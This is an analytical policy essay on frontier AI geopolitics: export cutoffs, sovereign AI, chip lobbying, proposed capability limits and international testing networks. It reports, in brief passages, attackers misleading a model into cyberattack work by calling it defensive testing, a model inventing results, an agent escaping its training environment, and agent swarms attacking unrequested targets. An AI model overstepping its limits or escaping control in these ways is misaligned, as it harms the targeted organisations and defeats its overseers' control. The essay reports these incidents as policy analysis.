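ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has to obey an American export order, but a criminal group or hostile intelligence service can try to evade it, for instance by opening an ordinary account under a false identity. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used one of the company's models to attack about thirty organisations, after telling the model that the work was defensive testing. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It also made up some results, so the attackers had to check its output by hand.

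Attackers can also download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards. How good are these models at hacking? In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through 41 recent browser-engine flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
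| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that company | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap. Even so, Kimi K3 was well behind on all three measures. But it once completed the attack on the simulated company's weakly defended network, which only closed models had done before. Odds of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

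The gap may not last. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Restricting access to Mythos gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them, but the defenders who most need that time may not have the model.

Countries without access to a frontier model still benefit when others use one to find flaws in shared software. If Cisco fixes a flaw in its routers, a ministry in Nairobi that uses the same routers only has to install the update. A country gets no such help with software that only it uses, such as its benefits system, unless it can search that software with a comparable model. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn governments not to neglect ordinary security for the sake of AI, because the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such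 as unpatched systems and default passwords.

### Export controls on a running model

Before June 2026, the American export controls in force on AI applied to hardware. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have extended them to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sorted countries into three tiers, with 18 close allies in the top tier.

The June order applied to people using a model that stayed on its servers. It is unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review explains. The Commerce Department had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, but in November it gave up that position for large Chinese customers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority for the order was plausible but the facts were unclear.

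Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, argue that the order demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. Companies usually prepare for a supplier that fails, but this supplier was working normally and the law forbade it to serve them. Most had no remedy under their contracts. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. The order had no published criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

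Dependence on another country's frontier models can be compared with dependence on its satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe, an ally for decades, to build Galileo. Russia revived its own system, and China built one.

Comparing frontier models to navigation systems explains why allies want alternatives, but it makes those alternatives look more affordable than they are. A navigation system does much the same job for decades, while the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a country that matched the frontier today would have to spend nearly six times as much per model two years later to stay level. Meanwhile, better methods halve the compute needed for any fixed level of performance about every eight months, so reproducing today's best model would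 take an eighth of the compute after two years. A determined government can therefore match the frontier of a year or two ago, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that keeping pace is unrealistic for nearly everyone. They recommend that countries instead be able to run a good model domestically, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Woodward and Rogoyski do not think June was an aberration, because governments tend to reuse a measure once it has worked and other developers have reportedly agreed to let officials approve who may use their strongest systems. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month at the government's request. Fable users got the model back in under three weeks, and ENISA got Mythos within about three months. So far Washington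 has delayed its allies' access more than denied it, but a three-month delay matters a good deal if attackers are 6 to 12 months behind.

### Four responses and what they cost

In 2023, 16 governments were backing "sovereign AI" projects, meaning publicly funded efforts to control some of the computers, models or data that a country relies on. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union were doing so, according to CNAS (2026). About 70 percent of the projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

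The United Arab Emirates agreed to American export conditions and to limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework agreement with the United States on an AI campus that would draw five gigawatts. The full campus would cost close to $200 billion at the going rate of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt. The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The agreement brings it closer to the frontier than almost any other country without a frontier laboratory, but it has given up some of its freedom to change sides, and the chips remain under American law. Epoch AI also warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

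Britain has put more into national capacity. The government committed £2 billion to increase public compute twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed) within a year. A group of British firms is building an open-weight national model. Britain's largest public machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. This spending gives Britain a fallback and the skill to judge models built elsewhere, but it still lost access to Fable in June, like everyone else. For poorer countries, even a fallback may be a poor use of money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption of AI can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier.

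AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a 2025 version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had built earlier versions on American models. Adapting an existing model usually costs less than $10 million. But anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and Beijing might block the next version's release abroad. Washington may also object. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights. If the United States regulated which open models its allies could use, an allied government's access to both its American supplier and its Chinese fallback might depend on the same American officials. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping copies of the weights on domestic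 machines.

The European Union is the main example of pooling. It aims to raise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme, some of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Tennessee, which has about 550,000. Europe would still import the chips, and its industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. Member states also have to agree on who gets the sites and the computing time, which is slow, while a model can be out of date within a year. Pooling makes most sense for things members can share without much argument, such as testing models or running a common fallback.

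### Pax Silica

The United States has also organised its partners into supply groupings. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore were early signatories of its declaration, and the UAE and India joined in early 2026. Some of these countries are chip suppliers, while Australia offers minerals and the UAE offers capital and energy.

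Membership brings a government into talks about inputs, which gives it some protection against surprises over chips. It gave no such protection over models, because the June order applied to foreigners everywhere, including citizens of countries that had signed the declaration six months earlier. If the G7's "trusted partners" idea became standing rules, it would provide that protection to its members, although Chatham House expects such a scheme to make excluded countries more afraid of falling behind.

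### American companies and Chinese open weights

American firms also depend on Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the use of these models a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

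Moonshot and Alibaba cannot take back a model that an American company runs on its own servers. The company would face the years of work needed to remove the model if the United States banned it or the company decided to stop using it.

Suppose a firm earns 100 a month with one model and would earn 60 with the next best. If the model's developer hosts it, the developer can reduce the firm's earnings to 60 overnight by cutting off access, so it can demand concessions worth up to 40. If the firm holds the weights, it keeps earning 100, and the developer can only withhold the next version. If that version would raise the firm's earnings to 110, the developer can demand at most 10. The developer's leverage grows as the old model ages, unless another developer releases something as good.

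Open weights don't remove dependence altogether. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so many users will rent chips from a cloud company, which can cut off their access. For a middle power, that company is often American. Chinese weights can also be a security risk if a model contains a hidden flaw, and holding a copy of the weights doesn't protect against that.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June ban drove foreign customers towards open models because no country can suddenly ban their use. It also says that China now has the larger share of the global AI market. That is wrong if share is measured by revenue, since Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. It may be true of usage, because revenue doesn't count companies that download a model for free. China would then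 have many users but, for the reasons above, rather little power over them.

### When dependent states follow, hedge and bargain

A government is likely to follow a patron when the patron offers something that nobody else can supply and the government has something to give in return, as the UAE did. Military protection makes this more likely. Hedging becomes more attractive each time the patron acts without warning. After the June order, President Emmanuel Macron said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. But he also expected progress within weeks on wider access to those same models (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Asking for access while paying for a fallback is sensible, because a government with a fallback is better able to refuse bad terms.

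Governments of countries without frontier models do have assets to bargain with. A large market gives them influence over AI companies, which earn a growing share of their revenue outside the United States. It gives them less influence over the US government, which overrode those companies' interests in June. Energy and sites for data centres are probably becoming more valuable, because in one 2026 survey American opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners, but the campus will still need foreign chips and software.

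In theory, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan hold the strongest assets, because the United States cannot replace their machines and factories soon. Threatening to withhold these would be hard, because ASML and TSMC would lose some of their best customers, and Taiwan and Japan rely on American military protection. More plausibly, the three countries could ask for guaranteed access to models as part of the chip deals that Washington wants anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies' cyber defenders.

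A country's votes in international bodies give it less influence over an administration that prefers bilateral deals. They can still help it influence shared rules or standards, particularly if it votes with other countries that lack frontier models.

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch because its staff were good at this work, and money can't buy that skill quickly. The June order made such work harder by shutting out foreign safety institutes along with other foreign users. A government that cannot examine a model has to rely on what the developer or the US government says about how dangerous it is. It also has good reason to use diplomacy to get access to frontier models before using it to limit them.

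## How AI companies shape what governments can agree

The US government can cut off foreign access to a frontier model overnight, but much of what it knows about that model comes from the company that built it. Anthropic admits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It then gives its own figures on how much AI research is now done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its compute. A government negotiating a limit on frontier AI would need such figures from every developer, but each developer still mostly decides what to release.

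### What each side needs from the other

Governments also depend on companies for AI models and for people who understand them. Publicly funded universities did much of the early research, but by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026).

Companies need export licences, electricity, public contracts and foreign customers, as well as protection from foreign spies and thieves. In July 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. A government can put far more pressure on Beijing over alleged theft than a company can.

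Chesterman suggests that the divide between public and private power may matter more for AI than the one between East and West or North and South. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which had its own army. In his view, users want these companies restrained but lack the leverage to do it, and the companies, which have that leverage, have no interest in restraint that would reduce their profits.

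Farrell and Newman emphasize the state more, since it can use a company's infrastructure to exert national power. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) combines their argument with Susan Strange's claim that markets have become the masters of governments. The two arguments are compatible because a government that gets power over other countries from its companies has a reason not to weaken them, even when it could.

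Waltz considered an actor powerful if it affects others more than they affect it. By that test, the US government was clearly more powerful than Anthropic in June 2026, when one Commerce Department order led the company to switch off two models for everyone. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, foreign chip companies also follow American export rules even where no law binds them, because defying the rules would cost too much. Chesterman's argument is stronger where a government needs a new law, a long court case or a company's willing help. He describes government lawyers as hopelessly outgunned in competition and copyright cases.

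### Nvidia's lobbying

In March 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI strategy should contain. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), no major technology company dared to suggest giving China the best American chips. Yet that summer Trump lifted his own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him in person. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if China did without them.

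Security experts, including former officials from Trump's first administration, called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick defended it on television, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. Phenomenal World reports that China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later, so Nvidia lost the sales it had persuaded the US government to allow.

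It's hard to say how much the lobbying achieved. The United States reportedly got easier access to Chinese minerals in return, so Trump had a reason to concede something anyway. Huang's lobbying may have mattered most in making chips the concession.

The US investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that may have diverted Nvidia chips to China, has since strained that influence. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board cited US government input when it said his return posed no national security risk.

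Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence. Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. At the time, Lutnick's department was responsible for enforcing the export rules against Nvidia's customers.

Congress was much less friendly. House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. According to the committees' count, reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026), he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. The count proves little without the questions he was asked. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman, 2026,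 *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned of a possible "cover-up", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren spoke of a "huge national security scandal", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

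The dispute is now about what the government told Nvidia. Members of both parties want to see the Commerce Department's communications with the company about Megaspeed (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

The affair makes it harder for Beijing to judge American promises about chips. The president listens to Nvidia, but that did not prevent the 16 November rule on remote use, and Congress may want even stricter rules. A Chinese negotiator who accepted limits on AI in exchange for access to chips would have to guess whose view would prevail a year later.

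### When a choice of customers acts as foreign policy

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its models from 9 July, though no American law required it to. Reuters reported that Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, which had their own models, quickly offered free usage to developers who switched. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and stopped serving companies, wherever they were based, that were more than half owned by entities from countries it does not serve, such as China.

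These were private embargoes, and they helped the target's own industry, as public embargoes do. A foreign government may well mistake them for American policy, although no official made the decision. Reis argues that AI companies already make geopolitical decisions that people normally expect states to make. Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026 when it chose the first organisations to receive Mythos, though the White House and the Commerce Department later stepped in.

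Private choices of this kind limit what a government can offer in negotiations. If Washington offered China access to American models as part of a deal, it would need companies willing to sell. If it promised an ally uninterrupted access, a company could still withdraw for its own reasons.

Company staff sometimes make these choices too. In 2018 Google's employees pressed the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Reis thinks skilled AI workers have unusual bargaining power because so few people can replace them, but also finds signs that they have resisted military work less in recent years. In a forum on technology billionaires, Atal, Utrata and colleagues trace much of technology companies' power to individual owners. Huang's direct access to Trump is consistent with this, though Huang owes much of that access to how badly the administration wants Nvidia to succeed.

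### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also shape an agreement by writing rules before governments do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Most of the well-known American developers signed, as did Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI.

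Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

The promise to publish was the easiest to check. The March 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, although xAI had published only a draft. Most of the leading American developers therefore met the deadline. Zhipu, the only original Chinese signatory, did not, and Mistral was also missing from the list.

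The promise to hold back is much harder to assess, because each company set its own thresholds and the commitments included no inspections or penalties. In April 2025 OpenAI followed the reasoning of a stag hunt when it revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The nearest thing to a real test came in September 2026, when OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

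Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety research and standards, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. None of the six companies is Chinese, so the forum helps American developers warn one another but gives them no regular way to warn Chinese developers.

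### A limit on capability

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Under the plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

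In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on his suggestion in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

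The suggested measure is perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. Take a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. The model's loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 and a loss of about 2.30. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity is 8 and its loss about 2.08. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a floor that no laboratory's score may fall below for the time being.

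Perplexity tracks what a model has learned, whereas a limit on compute misses the gains from better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Developers would have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data, because a model predicts text misleadingly well if it has already seen it.

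Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone. Loss describes a model after the first stage of its training, when it has only learned to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan argued that loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the most serious, because a company could obey the limit and still build a far more capable agent.

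The exchange did get two rivals to publish figures that they normally keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. It is unclear whether such disclosure makes a race safer, because the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh lead to opposite conclusions.

The proposal still lacks most of the terms an agreement would need. As Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

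### Where the Chinese developers stand

Altman and Brockman want "every frontier lab" to put human control first, which would include Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But OpenAI published the proposal on its own, and no Chinese developer has publicly joined it. Amodei's plan leaves Chinese companies out of the second step and relies on governments to bring them in later. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked Washington to lead the work on international standards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) questioned whether Beijing would trust the United States to define them.

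Chinese developers are some months behind American ones, so a limit set at today's American frontier would not constrain them at first. But if the limit didn't apply to China and American companies stopped there for a year, Chinese companies could catch up and then pass them. American companies would have little reason to stop unless they expected their rivals to face the same limit.

Chinese developers would be easier to check in one respect. If a company releases a model's weights from before reinforcement learning, anyone can measure the model's perplexity. For a closed American model, outsiders have to rely on the company or on evaluators inside it. But outsiders can't run this check themselves until the weights are released, so a developer could hide its best model by not releasing it.

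### What competition law allows

An agreement among rivals to sell less or improve more slowly looks much like a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal restriction of output (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

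Sharing safety information is much less risky. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, points out that airlines already do it, and the Obama administration made clear that companies may exchange information to defend against cyberattacks. Lehane doesn't expect to need a waiver. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Under Pachocki's version, each laboratory would adopt the common limits individually, which is probably safer than signing a contract, though a court can still infer an agreement from what companies say and do.

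Amodei wanted the government to mediate such talks or issue waivers. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July to exempt some safety cooperation. The administration was unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

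In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Even a weak case of this kind gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its scientists away from those at rival companies.

Legislation would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same statute aren't conspiring. An American waiver would be less useful for an international limit, since it would not bind competition authorities in Europe or China.

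### What a government can promise on its companies' behalf

A state that signs an agreement on AI mostly promises that other people will behave in a certain way. Suppose a company would gain b by breaking a limit, that its government would catch it with probability q, and that the penalty would be f. If the company cares only about money, it complies when

qf ≥ b.

If a company expects to gain $1 billion from a violation and has a 50 percent chance of escaping notice, the penalty must be at least $2 billion to deter it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A government with penalties of that size could sign a strict treaty in good faith and still see its companies ignore it.

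The US government can do far more damage than that with export law, which it used to keep Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. But export law concerns foreigners' access to technology, and no federal statute clearly lets the president stop an American company from training a model at home. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief Amodei asks Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Until such a law exists, the administration has to rely on voluntary arrangements such as its Accord on Super Intelligence, which also backs outside evaluators. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in September that passing anything soon would be "challenging".

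China's government has more control over its technology companies. Between 2020 and 2023 it broke up several of them, which reduced their share value by trillions of dollars. Chesterman notes that the US government or the EU might be unwilling to accept such losses.

| Means of control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and trade | Export licences, which can close foreign markets at once | Import approvals and direct instructions on what to buy |
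| Breaking up companies | Long court cases, which companies often win | Alibaba's division into six units |
| Training at home | No clear federal power, voluntary commitments | Regulators and the ruling party can intervene directly |
| Main obstacles | Courts, Congress and lobbying | Fear of slowing growth or falling behind |

Beijing refused most H200 chips even though Chinese internet companies wanted them, which shows how much control it has over those companies. If Xi promised to keep Chinese models below a limit, he could probably make companies comply. To hold American companies to such a limit, Trump would need their consent, a new law or a bold reading of an existing one.

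China could carry out an agreement more easily than the United States because its government has more control over AI laboratories, but that doesn't make its promise more trustworthy. The government could also order a laboratory to continue in secret, and few Chinese journalists, courts or legislators could expose it, so China would have more trouble proving that it had complied. American companies would find it harder to hide a breach because their staff, rivals and congressional committees would all have reasons to reveal it.

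### Whether companies help or hinder agreement

The argument that AI companies help governments reach agreement rests partly on what the companies know. Diplomats can't write a limit on capability without a way to measure it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to supply one. Evaluators inside the companies could also one day give other governments some assurance. Companies that want their rivals bound by the same rules also make it easier for politicians to support those rules. OpenAI argues for shared limits on the ground that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind.

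Critics see self-interest in the same proposals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading developers' plans "a cartel by another name". Gomez competes with those developers, but some critics who don't compete with them agree. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. A leading developer would benefit from rules that preserved its lead, which is a good reason to have someone else set and check the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

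Lobbying against restrictions is the more obvious kind of obstruction. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all signed the July 2026 letter that warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Whatever its merits, the letter defended the kind of release that is hardest for any government to reverse. On Reis's account, governments often need little persuading, because they want strong companies they can use against their rivals.

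Companies also want different things from China. Nvidia wants to sell it chips and has shown much less interest in limits on what buyers do with them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an understanding with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A deal between the US and Chinese governments would probably have to combine limits on AI with some access to chips, and neither company is lobbying for both.

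## How officials, scientists and unofficial dialogues prepare agreements

Before two presidents can agree to limit AI, someone has to work out what the limit means and how to measure it. American and Chinese officials had done little of that work when they first met to discuss AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who runs the Washington think tank's China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser at the time of the meeting, concedes that the talks produced no significant results but says they identified risks that needed more work.

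People below the level of leaders can do much of the preparation for an agreement. Technical staff can spend months working out a definition that leaders would not have time to settle at a summit. Former officials can test a proposal that their governments could disown, and they can keep meeting when their countries' leaders are barely speaking.

In 1974 Keohane and Nye used the term "transgovernmental relations" for direct dealings between parts of different governments that their leaders don't closely control. Officials who deal with each other regularly may start to coordinate policy themselves. They may also side with their foreign counterparts against other departments at home, as two countries' AI testing agencies might if both wanted earlier access to new models.

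In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas argued that experts influence governments most when governments are unsure what their own interests require. He wrote about epistemic communities, networks of specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. In his best-known case, Mediterranean countries whose ministries brought in marine scientists became the strongest supporters of a pollution agreement. Governments are unsure how dangerous frontier AI is, which gives scientists a chance to influence them. They are much surer that they don't want to fall behind, so expert advice will probably have less influence on decisions about competition.

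### Government testing bodies

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, is a clear example of transgovernmental relations. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They contribute technical staff and test methods and try to agree on how to measure what a model can do.

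American, British and Singaporean staff ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, standard tests of mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. These tests do not measure dangerous capabilities. The aim was to compare methods, so each team recorded choices such as how much randomness it allowed in the model's answers and how long an answer could be.

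Testing choices, such as how many tries a model gets, could decide whether it breaks an agreement. Suppose a treaty banned any model that could carry out more than half of a set of test cyberattacks. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts at each attack would carry out about 30 percent of the set if testers gave it one try at each, well below the limit. With five independent tries at each, it would carry out about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵) and be banned.

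Later exercises came closer to the risks that governments worry about. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a test, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It does not list the United States as a participant. The same three countries led a test of AI agents that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

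The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics the guidance covers, including how to choose a test, make results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. Members also published papers on questions the network hasn't settled. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible but hold back material that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Negotiators could use much of this work to write a treaty's technical annex. They would still have to decide how much capability is too much, because the guidance doesn't set that limit.

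The network's purpose has also shifted. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network's July guidance, *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), presents good testing as a way to support "trusted adoption" of AI. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, so the change probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

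But America's stated aims in the network make it harder to imagine China joining. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the United States takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

China was never a member of the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that the network left China out at the start, and that Beijing then set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China describes the association as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that it brings together leading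 experts but faces obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on testing, standards and protecting critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026)). These subjects overlap with the network's, so the two could compare methods without China becoming a member.

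Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and narrower cooperation in larger groups of countries. Ten friendly members can agree on test settings fairly quickly, but an agreement with China is the hardest to reach.

Even when countries are allies, their technical staff can't protect their work from decisions by more senior officials. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which includes the American institute, issued an order that shut the British institute out of Anthropic's newest models.

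### The International AI Safety Report

Scientists contribute separately through the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The second edition, published in February 2026, draws on existing research (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired its writing team of more than 30 people, and Britain's AI Security Institute and the Quebec institute Mila provided the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed in all. Governments supplied advisers but had no veto over the text.

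Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated someone to the advisory panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, but the United States did not. The first edition carried the Commerce Department's name, but Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on drafts of the second and then declined to back it. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were pulling back from international efforts.

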